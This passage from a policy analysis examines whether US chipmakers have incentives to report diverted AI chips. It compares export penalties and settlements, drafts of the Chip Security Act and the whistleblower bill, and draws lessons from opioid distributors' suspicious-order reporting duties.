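So far the company has had a violation of its own to disclose. But a chipmaker that honestly sold chips to a buyer in Malaysia and discovers a year later that the chips are in Shenzhen has probably broken no rule. Unless it now has to correct a statement it made to BIS, it can stop dealing with the buyer and say nothing, at little legal risk.

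Suppose Congress made this silence a violation with the same maximum penalty. If the chance of discovery is 50 percent, the expected cost of silence to the company is now 0.5 × $1,574 million = $787 million. The company did nothing wrong in the original sale, so reporting costs it only the $551 million in lost profit, and it will report.

The same duty looks different to a company that hasn't yet checked. Say there is a 10 percent chance that the customer is diverting its chips. Checking then has an expected cost of

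0.10 × $551 million ≈ $55 million

on top of the inspectors' wages. If BIS can punish the company only for staying silent about diversion that it knew of, not checking costs nothing. Before the new duty, the company could have checked more freely, since it could have kept whatever it found to itself. A duty to report without a duty to check therefore gives companies that already know a reason to speak, and gives everyone else a reason not to find out.

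In practice, not looking carries some risk, because officials can infer knowledge from deliberate avoidance. If b is the chance that they would succeed, not looking has an expected cost of b × $787 million when the customer is in fact diverting chips. This is less than the $551 million cost of finding out and reporting as long as b is below 70 percent. It seems to be well below 70 percent, since Lawfare describes BIS as reportedly reluctant to impose even civil penalties without evidence that a company positively knew of a violation.

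It is also easier to prove that a chipmaker deliberately avoided learning about diversion if it switched off a working tracking system than if it never started tracking. For a company's lawyers, this makes starting to track the riskiest decision. The proposed Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to check for diversion as well as report it, so they could no longer escape liability by staying ignorant.

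Chipmakers consider more than penalties. Nvidia decided to require foreign neoclouds to use its tracking software, though no law obliged it to, when it was under pressure from Congress and had export licences to win. Where that pressure is weak, the calculation above probably describes a company's incentives better.

### Three settlements without disclosure

The worked example assumed the maximum penalty. Three large settlements show how much actual penalties have varied. None of the companies involved got credit for disclosing first.

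| Company | Product and buyer | Value of sales | Penalty | Penalty as a multiple of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate (2023) | Hard drives for Huawei | About $1.1 billion | $300 million | 0.27 |
| Cadence (2025) | Chip-design tools for a Chinese military university | About $45 million | Over $140 million, including criminal penalties | About 3 |
| Applied Materials (2026) | Chip-making equipment for SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer | About $126 million | $252 million | 2 |

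Applied Materials paid the statutory maximum for 56 shipments, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). The penalty was the second-highest that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had ever imposed, according to its *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). If the company had disclosed the shipments and received the 50 percent discount that Bosch received, it would have saved about $126 million. The $1,574 million in the example is therefore possible in principle, though it would be more than five times the largest penalty BIS has ever imposed.

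Seagate's penalty was the largest, but it was only about a seventh of the maximum. BIS estimated that it was still more than twice the company's net profit on the sales, because hard drives earn thin margins. But at the same rate, a chipmaker's penalty on $787 million worth of chips would be about $215 million, well below the $551 million profit on one further order. The chipmaker would then make more money by not reporting, even if discovery were certain and BIS waived the whole penalty for disclosure.

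Cadence paid more than the civil maximum because it also pleaded guilty to a criminal charge. The university had bought Cadence's tools under another name, and prosecutors said that some employees in China had hidden the buyer's identity from their colleagues. The company was still penalized, which counts against the idea that executives are safe as long as they don't hear bad news, at least when their own employees took part in the sale.

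*Should We Voluntarily Self-Disclose?* (Long, 2026) compares the much larger penalty paid by Applied Materials with those of GlobalFoundries and Teledyne FLIR, which disclosed their violations and paid $500,000 and $1 million. The gap is weaker evidence for disclosure than it seems. The violations at GlobalFoundries and Teledyne FLIR may have been much smaller or less serious, so most of the difference may have nothing to do with disclosure. The comparison also leaves out companies that stayed silent and were never caught, which makes silence look more expensive than it is.

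All three large settlements concerned companies that had themselves supplied a barred buyer, whether openly, through a foreign subsidiary, or under the buyer's false name. They are good evidence of what a company risks when it has its own violation to hide. But chip smuggling usually involves an apparently lawful customer passing the goods on, and the settlements don't show BIS punishing a supplier for failing to notice this.

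### Rewards for chip-smuggling whistleblowers

Congress could make it riskier for companies to stay silent by rewarding insiders who report violations. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing our Chips Act for this purpose in April 2025. BIS would set up a secure website for tips and pay rewards from a fund financed by export fines, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). According to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, the House version would give informants 10 to 30 percent of the money collected when their information led to a fine of more than $1 million. On a penalty the size of Applied Materials', that would be $25 million to $76 million. People who are not US citizens could also claim rewards, and informants could sue an employer that retaliated.

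The model for rewarding informants is the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which has helped generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade, according to IAPS's *Issue Brief*. Securities fraud usually leaves documents in the offices of companies that can pay. Some chip smuggling does too, but if a shell company disappears, there is no fine from which to pay a reward. An informant would therefore have more to gain by exposing a rich supplier that knew of the diversion than by exposing the smuggler.

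In the reporting condition, rewards raise q. Suppose that 20 people at a chipmaker know about a diversion and that each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

This is well above the 35 percent threshold in the worked example, though below 85 percent. The company would also have a reason to report quickly, because it loses its credit for self-disclosure if an employee's tip has already led to an inquiry. The true figure could be much lower, because real employees do not decide independently. They share managers and lawyers, and may all be loyal or all be frightened.

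Rewards for tips do less to reduce a chipmaker's incentive not to look for diversion. If the chipmaker collects no location data, its employees have none to report, and the prospect of rewards makes collecting it slightly riskier for the company. But outsiders can also know about diversion. A warehouse worker in Malaysia who saw staff relabelling crates could send a tip even if the chipmaker tracked nothing, so it matters that foreigners could claim rewards.

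The Senate passed the bill on 20 May 2026, according to Bill Sponsor's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). It was pending in the House on 11 June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). Later that month, Kean's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026) proposed adding the bill's text to a larger one. If the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act has not become law when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

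### Civil suits over chips in Russian weapons

Private lawsuits could in principle punish a company for not looking, because a plaintiff who alleges negligence can argue that the company should have known. Lawyers for five Ukrainians injured or killed in Russian attacks filed such suits in Texas state court in December 2025, accusing Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser of letting chips reach Russian and Iranian weapons makers. The lawyers said the companies had "extensive notice" from governments and the press and had not taken reasonable measures to stop it, according to The Texas Lawbook. The companies moved the suits to federal court, where they became a single case.

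At a hearing in May 2026, the companies argued that federal export law left no room for state negligence claims, and that nobody had linked their chips to the particular weapons that hit the plaintiffs. A lawyer for Texas Instruments said that its lawful products had got into Russian weapons "somehow — we don't know how" (Curriden 2026, *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*). The plaintiffs' lawyer replied that export law required the companies to know their customers and look for red flags. When Judge Sidney Fitzwater asked how anyone could know what ordinary care was, the plaintiffs' lawyer cited "expert testimony and common sense."

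The judge dismissed the case on 1 July 2026 (Curriden 2026, *Judge*). He found that the plaintiffs had not shown that the companies' conduct caused their injuries, but he rejected the argument that federal law barred the claims. No appeal or amended complaint seems to have become public since.

The causation ruling gives chipmakers some comfort, because a plaintiff has to trace a particular chip from the factory through several resellers to a particular missile and show that the company's carelessness let it through. This would be even harder with AI chips, because a person harmed by a weapon or a cyberattack could rarely tell which chips had helped to develop it. Tracking data could supply part of the missing evidence by showing where a chip went and when its maker found out. A chipmaker worried about lawsuits might see this as another reason not to collect the data.

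The other half of the ruling could instead give chipmakers a reason to look for diverted chips. If other courts also allow state claims alongside export law, a company could one day have to explain to a jury why it did not use an available tool. Nvidia's free software would make it easier to argue that ordinary care includes checking where chips are.

Plaintiffs have begun to argue that manufacturers should build in controls. In August 2026 a suit accused Ubiquiti, an American maker of networking equipment, of refusing to include "kill-switch safeguards" in products that Russian forces allegedly use to hunt civilians, according to Out-Law. Causation may be easier to show than in the Texas case, where the claim is that a company's component ended up inside a missile, because here the claim is that Russian units use Ubiquiti's working equipment as a command system.

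## The Chip Security Act's duties to check and to report

Under current law, a chipmaker can avoid most of its liability for diversion by not looking for it, and can usually keep quiet about what it does find. The Chip Security Act is meant to change both. It would require the Commerce Department to make sure someone can check where exported AI chips have gone, and most versions would also require companies to report suspected problems to BIS. Lawmakers have rewritten the bill several times since May 2025, and small changes in wording have greatly changed what a company could leave unreported.

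### From a House bill to the defence bill

The first version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), dates from 15 May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it and has led the effort in the House with Foster. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the bill gained new urgency when prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges a week before the vote.

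Supporters then tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By July the Act was due to go into the Senate's version of that bill with two other chip bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Of those two, the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chip-making equipment.

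On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three. He had not signalled support for them before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and needed only Scott's approval.

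The Chip Security Act is among the measures agreed for the defence bill, but negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December, so nobody outside the talks can yet tell which reporting clause it contains. Congress still has to pass the bill and President Trump has to sign it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Marketplace that Trump wants the military spending and will have to sign almost anything that comes with it (*Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?*, 2026).

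### What each version would require

Every version of the Act gives orders to the Secretary of Commerce, who would then write rules for companies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a replacement proposed in July 2025, marks its changes to the May bill and so shows the wording of both. In August, Huizenga (2025) drafted nearly the same provisions for that year's defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*. The latest full text is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Huizenga (2026) proposed in June for this year's defence bill.

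| | May 2025 bill | July and August 2025 drafts | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export the chip | The same | Commerce would decide |
| Chips covered | AI chips and computers in listed export categories | The same, but Commerce may limit them to data-centre products | Data-centre products only, without ordinary processors or network switches |
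| Methods that count | Location verification by any technical or physical means | On-site audits, certification by a US company, timing signals or another method Commerce trusts | The same, plus statements from other organisations Commerce finds reliable |
| What triggers a report | Credible information that the chip is in the wrong place, has the wrong user or has suffered tampering | The same | A check fails to confirm that the chip has not been diverted, if Commerce requires reports at all |
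| How soon to report | "Promptly" | "Promptly" | After a "reasonable time" to verify or repair, which Commerce would set |
| When the rules are due | 180 days after the Act becomes law | One year | One year |
| Penalty for silence | None specified | None specified | The same as for other export violations |

The duty to check is weaker than it looks. The May bill required mechanisms that "implement" location verification, the August draft required one that "permits" it, and the June amendment requires one that "enables" reliable verification of whether a chip has been diverted. A chip can permit a check that nobody ever runs. None of these texts sets how often a company must check, and they describe the timing of audits and company statements only as "periodic". Commerce could set an interval in its rules. If it didn't, a chipmaker could install the feature, seldom use it and argue that it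 had complied, which would restore much of the advantage of not looking.

Under the texts since July 2025, Commerce could also choose a method that involves no signals, such as a yearly stocktake at the data centre. At the December hearing Senator Warren said that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", but these texts don't guarantee that.

Certification mainly suits American cloud companies with data centres abroad. Such a company could periodically certify that all its chips are accounted for, if it can show that it controls them continuously. The June amendment also allows certification by any organisation that Commerce considers reliable, but it sets detailed conditions only for American companies. A foreign neocloud with a clean record might therefore be able to certify its own chips on easier terms.

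All versions of the Act apply to chips when a company exports them or passes them on abroad. Chips already in foreign data centres would mostly be exempt, even if they were poorly tracked. The June amendment also doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, so chips that a smuggler bought there and hid in an outgoing shipment might have no tracking.

### What silence would cost

Under the 2025 texts, BIS could probably have punished companies for not reporting diversions if it had written the duty to report into its existing regulations. The June amendment removes the doubt by treating any breach of the Act or its rules as a violation of the main export control law. The maximum civil penalty under that law for a large shipment is twice the value of the transaction. In the earlier worked example, with one further order at stake, that penalty would make reporting a known diversion cheaper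 for the chipmaker than staying silent whenever the chance of discovery was above 35 percent.

It isn't clear that the Act would push the chance of discovery that high. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), an official estimate of the committee's version, puts the extra work for BIS at ten full-time employees, who would cost $12 million through 2031. The office expected very few additional people and companies to face penalties, and less than $500,000 in extra revenue over a decade. The maximum penalty on a single shipment of six GB300s would exceed that:

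2 × 6 × $45,000 = $540,000

Budget officials may have forecast low fines because they expect companies to obey the new rules, and they have little reason to guess high. Still, the forecast is odd for a law aimed at smuggling on the scale that Epoch AI describes.

The Secretary could also waive the requirements. The June amendment sets a fairly demanding test for this, which he would apply himself. He would have to find that tracking placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and was inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers had not dealt with competition from untracked foreign chips. He would also have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days before granting a waiver.

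### Who decides that a chip has been diverted

Supporters of the bill stress that the company would run the checks itself and tell the government only after confirming a diversion. This would protect honest customers' privacy, since an American agency would not be monitoring, for example, the data centre of a Malaysian bank that rents chips. BIS would also not hold a live map of the world's AI computers that hackers could steal. The arrangement may fit more easily with foreign laws that restrict the movement of data, which Commerce would have to consider under the June amendment.

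But the company that would lose the customer would also decide whether there was anything to report. BIS would see only cases in which the company had concluded that its customer was a smuggler, so it could not question a decision to accept an innocent explanation.

A company that waited for confirmation would also miss most diversion, because timing signals can rarely confirm that a chip is in China. A smuggler can block the chip from replying, which would make it look much like a chip with a bad connection. To confirm diversion, the company would usually have to seek out a serial number, a photograph or a witness.

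The wording of the bill is stricter than the supporters' description. Suppose a company has one of the following pieces of evidence about a missing chip:

- The chip has stopped replying.
- The chip has stopped replying and the customer refuses to let an inspector see it.
- A photograph shows the chip's serial number in a data centre in Shenzhen.

A company that reported only confirmed diversions would wait for proof, such as a photograph. The 2025 texts require a report when the company has "credible information". A refused inspection might well qualify, though the company's lawyers could argue that it showed only an uncooperative customer. Under the 2026 wording, getting no response could be enough, because a report is due when the checks "fail to confirm" that the chip has not been diverted.

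This double negative shifts the burden of proof. Before reporting a good customer, staff would only have to notice that a check had failed and that nobody had fixed the problem in time, without deciding whether the customer was probably breaking the law. Investigators could later establish both facts from the company's records, so executives would find it much harder to claim that they had never had enough evidence.

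It is less certain whether a company would have to report at all. The committee's March 2026 version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), requires a final rule that "includes" this reporting duty. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment changes "includes" to "may include". BIS can already attach reporting conditions to export licences, so an optional clause would mostly repeat a power it has. It would also leave the choice to a department whose leaders, according to insiders, have impeded investigations into chip smuggling. The final defence bill could use either wording or a new one.

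Commerce might have an honest reason to hesitate, because reporting every failed check could produce far too many reports. Suppose companies track a million chips abroad and 1 percent of them fail a monthly check because of repairs, storage or network faults:

1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 chips a month

That would be 1,000 chips a month for each of the ten extra employees, who would also write rules and process licences. Companies could group the chips by customer, leaving far fewer cases to read. Allowing a "reasonable time" to verify or repair would remove many more. But if Commerce made that period long, smugglers would benefit most, since they need only a few days to fly a server from Malaysia to China.

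### A chip that stops responding for 60 days

Suppose a server maker gets a licence to send a server to a neocloud's data centre near Kuala Lumpur. One of the chips inside replies to the chipmaker's landmark server until 1 March and then stops replying. By 30 April it has not replied for 60 days, and the neocloud says it has put the chip in storage.

Without the Act, a chipmaker would generally have no duty to tell anyone about diverted chips, unless it had to correct an earlier statement to BIS.

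Under the May 2025 bill, the chip would have needed some form of location verification, so a company that used signals for this would probably notice that the chip had stopped replying. But the chip could plausibly be in storage, and 60 days without a reply is hardly credible information that it has left Malaysia. The company could file nothing, and BIS would not know that the replies had stopped. If the chipmaker's logs showed that someone had deliberately disabled the tracking software, that would count as tampering, which the licence holder must report. But in this case the server maker holds the licence, so the chipmaker would have no duty to report the tampering, and the server maker, without the logs, wouldn't know about it.

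The July and August 2025 drafts have the same trigger, but they let Commerce accept audits or certification instead of signals. If the neocloud's chips were subject only to a yearly audit, outsiders might not notice anything until the auditor arrived. If an American cloud company owned the chip instead, it could certify, perhaps truthfully, that the chip was in its storeroom.

Under the March 2026 version, how soon BIS learns that the chip has lost contact depends on the time limits Commerce sets in its rule. Suppose Commerce requires a successful check every 30 days and allows another 30 days for repairs. If the chip misses its check on 31 March, the company responsible has until 30 April to restore contact or have someone find the chip in the storeroom. If it does neither, it must report the chip, and BIS knows by day 60. With 90 days for repairs, the report would not be due until 29 June.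 If Commerce relied on yearly audits instead, the lost contact would not count as a failed check.

The June 2026 amendment would produce the same result only if Commerce had decided to require reports. Otherwise, the company might know about the silent chip while BIS did not. Under the amendment, BIS could demand information from companies to keep a record of each chip's location and user, but it would have no particular reason to ask about this chip that day.

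A single chip that fails to reply hardly justifies an investigation, but 500 of them at the same neocloud would. None of the texts distinguishes between these cases. A sensible rule would give companies more time to trace one chip than a batch, because an ordinary fault can easily explain one missing reply but is much less likely to explain hundreds from different servers.

### The arguments for the bill

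The sponsors defend the bill mainly on national security grounds. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Mast said that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they won't reach the Chinese military. FDD Action, which lobbies for tougher policies towards China, urged lawmakers in its *Action Alert* (2026) to support the bill as a way to detect and prevent smuggling. This is a good argument for checking chips, but it doesn't settle who should check them. A company that controls the reports can still withhold the information needed for the confidence Mast describes.

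The 2025 texts also include a commercial argument that may appeal to the chip industry. If the government could see that chips were staying where they were supposed to be, it could allow larger shipments to more countries with less paperwork. The June 2026 amendment would have Commerce recommend such changes in its first report to Congress. A chipmaker would then benefit from honest checks, at least if BIS rewarded companies for the quality of their tracking and did not cut their access whenever they found a diverted chip.

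The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the campaign arm of a nonprofit concerned with dangers from advanced AI, cites the H100 prototypes as evidence that the technology is ready. The group doesn't sell chips or tracking software, but it wants stricter rules for AI. The prototypes show that location checks are possible, but not whether a smuggler could defeat the checks.

Companies that sell tracking tools also back the bill, and they stand to make money from it. If Commerce required timing signals, chip designers would need software and someone would have to run the landmark servers. These companies would gain much less if Commerce accepted yearly audits. They may be right that signals are better, since a signal can reveal a problem within days. But buyers should test the products against people trying to cheat before relying on the companies' assurances.

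### The arguments against the bill

The chip industry has an even larger commercial interest. In September 2026 Nvidia and its rival AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the defence bill's chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). The industry's public doubts about feasibility deserve little weight if Foster's account of Nvidia's private view is right.

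Lawmakers have met many of the industry's technical objections. The May 2025 bill would have had Commerce study ways to check what a chip was computing and to alter illegally acquired chips. The August draft dropped both, stated that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, and exempted factories such as TSMC's that make chips to other companies' designs. The June amendment also does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to the hardware. A chipmaker that still opposes the bill is therefore objecting mainly to the cost of checking, the risk of losing foreign customers or the consequences of what the checks might reveal.

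The risk of losing customers deserves the most attention. Tiahrt (2026) argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that the chip measures don't belong in the defence bill and would harm the American chip industry. If foreign buyers turned to untracked chips from another country, the US would lose the sales and wouldn't know where the chips went. But buyers have few good alternatives while Nvidia's chips are scarce, and Nvidia now requires foreign neoclouds to use its own tracking software, so it evidently doesn't expect tracking to drive most of them away.

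China's embassy in Washington has also objected, saying that the three bills would cause "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The objection seems aimed at the whole package, and the Chip Security Act is the least disruptive of the three bills because it adds checks to exports that are already lawful.

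Rehman, who supports the bill and notes having no legal training, criticises it as too slow. If Trump signed the defence bill on 20 December 2026, Commerce's first report would be due in mid-July 2027, its draft rule in mid-September and its final rule in December. Commerce would then have until late 2028 to assess better methods and could take up to two more years to require them. Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines but gives no direct evidence. A year is a reasonable time to write a rule for companies that have never had to verify where their chips are, but it is less reasonable for Nvidia, which already has software it could adapt.

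### What would close the gaps

Congress could use the final text to close most of the gaps, and Commerce could close many of them in its rules. The simplest improvement would be to require a report when a chip has gone a fixed time without a successful check, for example 60 days, or seven days if more than 50 chips at one site stop passing checks together. Any published threshold would leave staff less room to excuse a large customer. Smugglers would also learn the thresholds and try to stay below them, so companies would need to inspect some smaller cases at random too.

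The duty to report should fall on whoever holds the data. In the silent-chip example, the rule could require the chipmaker to report a failed check to both the server maker and BIS. Otherwise, each company in the supply chain could reasonably believe reporting was somebody else's job. Commerce could adopt such a rule under the June amendment, which tells it to seek public comment on who should have the duty and how companies should share information.

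Companies should also have to keep the raw data, including failed checks and the reasons staff gave for closing each case. With Fleet Intelligence, the customer now chooses how long Nvidia's service keeps its readings. A smuggler could choose a short period, and investigators might then find no record of when a chip stopped reporting or who had noticed. Instead of sending all the data to BIS, the company could store it securely for, say, five years and release it only if an auditor or a court asked for it. This would preserve much of the privacy that supporters value.

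An outside auditor could then check the company's decisions without reviewing every case. Suppose staff have wrongly dismissed 5 percent of their alerts. If the auditor examined 60 alerts chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one bad decision would be:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

At the same error rate, reviewing the 11 transactions that Super Micro's board committee examined would have given only about a 43 percent chance of finding at least one bad decision. The auditor would have to choose the sample, since a company could otherwise offer its 60 cleanest files. The auditor would also need to be able to recognise a bad decision, which might mean visiting a warehouse in Malaysia as well as reading the company's explanation.

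Those visits should come without warning. Rehman points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a customer could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. Prosecutors describe something similar in the Super Micro case, where the defendants allegedly deceived inspectors about servers that had already gone to China. An unannounced visit would give a smuggler less time to prepare, but the customer would have to agree to such visits before receiving the chips.

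Finally, Commerce would need to know which chips to ask about. The 2025 and 2026 texts let it keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, but Rehman argues that they should require it to. In August 2025, the drafters were still asking, in a bracketed note, what kind of record the companies would have to help maintain. The June amendment lets Commerce demand the information from anyone involved in designing, selling or distributing the chips. That would include the server makers, whose sales seem to account for much of the 50,000-chip gap in Nvidia's count for Megaspeed. With their records and Nvidia's in one place, BIS could have looked for the missing chips without waiting for Nvidia to correct its figures.

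## Opioid distributors and banks under duties to report suspicious customers

The Chip Security Act could oblige chipmakers to report their own customers. American drug distributors and banks have had similar duties for decades. Distributors reported very few suspicious customers to the authorities, while banks now file more reports than investigators can follow up.

### The rule on suspicious drug orders

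Drug distributors buy medicines from manufacturers and deliver them to pharmacies. These include opioids, painkillers such as oxycodone that are addictive and can kill in high doses. Distributors of opioids must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), run a system for spotting suspicious orders, and report those orders to the agency. Suspicious orders include those that are unusually large or frequent, or that differ substantially from a normal pattern.

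Pillard (2017) called this duty "relatively modest" in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration*, a federal appeals court opinion. The distributor only has to pass on basic facts about an order, which the DEA can combine with reports from the rest of the supply chain. After reporting, the distributor can either refuse the order or investigate it and ship the drugs if it finds that diversion is unlikely.

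The DEA accused Masters, a distributor, of supplying rogue internet pharmacies. In 2009 Masters paid $500,000 to settle, then built a computer program to hold unusual orders. For example, if a pharmacy's highest monthly total in the past six months was 8,000 tablets, the program would hold an order that brought its 30-day total to 9,000. Staff then had to phone the pharmacy, check its explanation independently and get a list of everything it had dispensed in the latest month.

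The program flagged the orders, but the staff often removed the flags by deleting the held orders or reducing them until they looked normal. They then filled the reduced orders without telling the DEA. One pharmacy explained its large purchases partly by saying it served two small nursing homes, but nobody at Masters recorded the homes' names or how many people lived there. Another was paying Masters $39 for oxycodone when insurers reimbursed only $32, so it was unclear how it could make a profit. Employees noted that they were filling some orders "with reservation", but still didn't report them.

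The DEA revoked Masters' registration, and the two sides disagreed about how much evidence makes an order reportable. An administrative judge thought Masters had to report a held order only if its staff concluded that the pharmacy was probably diverting drugs, and by that test she found one failure to report. The head of the DEA said suspicion requires much less evidence than that, and found hundreds of failures. In June 2017 the appeals court sided with the DEA, ruling that an order the program held was suspicious unless staff had dispelled the suspicion.

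The court upheld the revocation because Masters had failed to report suspicious orders, so it didn't have to decide whether the DEA had stretched the rule on shipping, as Masters claimed. Lawyers nonetheless sometimes cite the case as a ruling on shipping. The court did explain that a distributor that reports an order and refuses to fill it need not investigate. If the distributor wants to ship the order, it has to conduct a real investigation, document the customer's explanation and resolve every warning sign.

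The "credible information" trigger in the 2025 drafts of the Chip Security Act resembles the administrative judge's test. The 2026 wording makes a failed check the trigger. This is closer to the DEA's reading, under which the same records showed hundreds of violations.

### Sixteen reports from 1.6 million orders

McKesson, one of the largest distributors, reported even less. It paid $13.25 million in 2008 over its handling of suspicious orders and designed a new compliance programme. From June 2008 to May 2013 it processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled substances in Colorado and reported 16 of them, about one in 100,000, according to the Justice Department's *McKesson Agrees to Pay Record $150 Million Settlement for Failure to Report*.

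Most of the orders were presumably legitimate, and nobody has published how many McKesson should have reported. But if only one in a thousand was suspicious, McKesson should have filed about 1,600 reports. All 16 reports it did file for Colorado related to a single customer it had recently dropped, so it apparently reported no current customers there.

In January 2017 McKesson agreed to pay $150 million, a record at the time. It also had to suspend sales of controlled substances from distribution centres in four states and hire an independent monitor. Its rival Cardinal Health had settled for $34 million the month before (DEA, *United States Reaches $34 Million Settlement With Cardinal Health For Civil Penalties*, 2016). According to the DEA, a smaller company, Morris & Dickson, later admitted failing to report thousands of unusually large orders and gave up one of its two registrations.

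The fines were too late and too small to change much. McKesson was the fifth-largest company in the United States, according to Bangor Daily News' *Largest US drug distributor to pay $150 million in opioid settlement* (2017). Its two penalties from 2008 to 2017 totaled $163.25 million, or about $18 million a year, which a company of that size could treat as a cost of doing business. The second penalty came almost four years after the period it covered, and by then the managers who had let the orders through might have changed jobs.

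The DEA had a stronger threat, an immediate suspension order, which stops a company's sales of controlled drugs at once. It issued 59 of these in fiscal year 2011 and only 6 in 2017, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts to Control* (2019). The earlier numbers were high partly because of two big operations against Florida pill sellers. But DEA staff told the inspector general that the agency also slowed down after a judge criticised its evidence against Cardinal Health in 2012. By the reporting condition for chipmakers, distributors were better off staying silent, because both the penalty and the chance of discovery were low.

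Shareholders eventually pursued individual directors. In August 2025, directors of Cencora, the third of the big distributors, agreed to a settlement of more than $111 million with pension funds that accused them of ignoring years of red flags (Bloomberg Law, *Cencora Directors Reach $111 Million Deal on Opioid Claims*, 2025). The settlement may make other boards more careful, but it came too late to limit the shipments of pills.

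### Sales data that the DEA barely used

The DEA could have found many of these pharmacies without the distributors' compliance staff. Manufacturers and distributors must also send it records of their ordinary sales of the most dangerous drugs, and by 2020 they were reporting more than 72 million transactions a year, according to *Drug Control* (2020), a study by Congress's audit office, the GAO. If someone had checked that data, a pharmacy that bought ten times as many opioids as its neighbours would have stood out.

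The DEA's field offices asked for about 800 analyses of the companies' data in 2018, and its headquarters compared drug purchases with local population every quarter. But the agency had no algorithms that continuously flagged unusual transactions. Some companies sent their data monthly and others quarterly, and the inspector general found that the DEA often waited a full year for all the data it needed for a full analysis, during which pharmacies could do a great deal of harm.

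The DEA's handling of the suspicious-order reports was worse. About 1,400 manufacturers and distributors had to file them, yet the central database held reports from only eight, all of which had signed special agreements with the DEA after earlier violations. The others sent their reports to local field offices. When the inspector general asked several of those offices for the reports, staff could not find them. One DEA manager called the database a "joke". GAO learned that some offices kept the reports in paper folders.

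In the Masters case, the court accepted that distributors must report because DEA investigators can combine reports from the whole supply chain, but two years later the inspector general found that the DEA had no working way to combine most of them. Masters still deserved to lose, because it had promised to file its reports and could not have known that they would end up in a folder. But a distributor that never heard back about its reports might well conclude that nobody would notice if it stopped filing them.

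The DEA was also slow to restrict supply. It sets a yearly limit on how much of each drug manufacturers may produce. It let the limit for oxycodone rise to more than four times its 2002 level by 2013, and made no significant cut until 2017. A government agency has no sales to protect, but it can still be slow, short of staff or organised in a way that rewards the wrong work. DEA investigators told the inspector general that headquarters judged field offices on completing a fixed schedule of inspections, which left little time to pursue the pharmacies they suspected.

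Distributors had one fair complaint, that each could see only its own sales. In February 2019 the DEA began letting them look up how many other distributors had supplied a prospective customer in the latest six months of data and how much each had sold, but not the distributors' names (DEA, 2019). This was a sensible improvement, but at first a company could look up only one pharmacy at a time and had a single login for all its staff.

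### The 2022 settlement and its clearinghouse

State and local governments eventually sued, which made not reporting suspicious customers expensive for distributors. In February 2022 McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora) committed to pay up to about $19.5 billion over 18 years, according to their statement on Business Wire. They had proposed $21 billion in a July 2021 Business Wire announcement, before it was clear who would join, and 46 states eventually did. The companies still dispute the allegations.

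Subtracting AmerisourceBergen's $6.1 billion and Cardinal's $6.0 billion from the total leaves about $7.4 billion for McKesson, nearly 50 times its record fine of 2017. Paying over 18 years makes the penalty much easier to bear, but it is still far larger than the 2017 fine. It came after hundreds of thousands of deaths, and for conduct that went back many years.

The distributors also agreed to use data-based limits for ten years on how much each pharmacy can order before an order counts as suspicious, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The New York Times reported in 2023 that pharmacies under these limits were having trouble getting medicines for patients with real prescriptions. The terms don't cover every buyer, because the *Distributor Settlement Agreement* (2022) excludes hospital pharmacies and long-term care facilities from its definition of customers.

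The most relevant part of the settlement for chips is a clearinghouse, an outside operator that will combine the three companies' sales data. Suppose each distributor held any order that took a pharmacy above 10,000 tablets a month. A pharmacy could buy 9,000 from each of the three without having an order held, but the clearinghouse would see the total of 27,000. It would also receive the names of pharmacies that a distributor had dropped or turned away over drug concerns.

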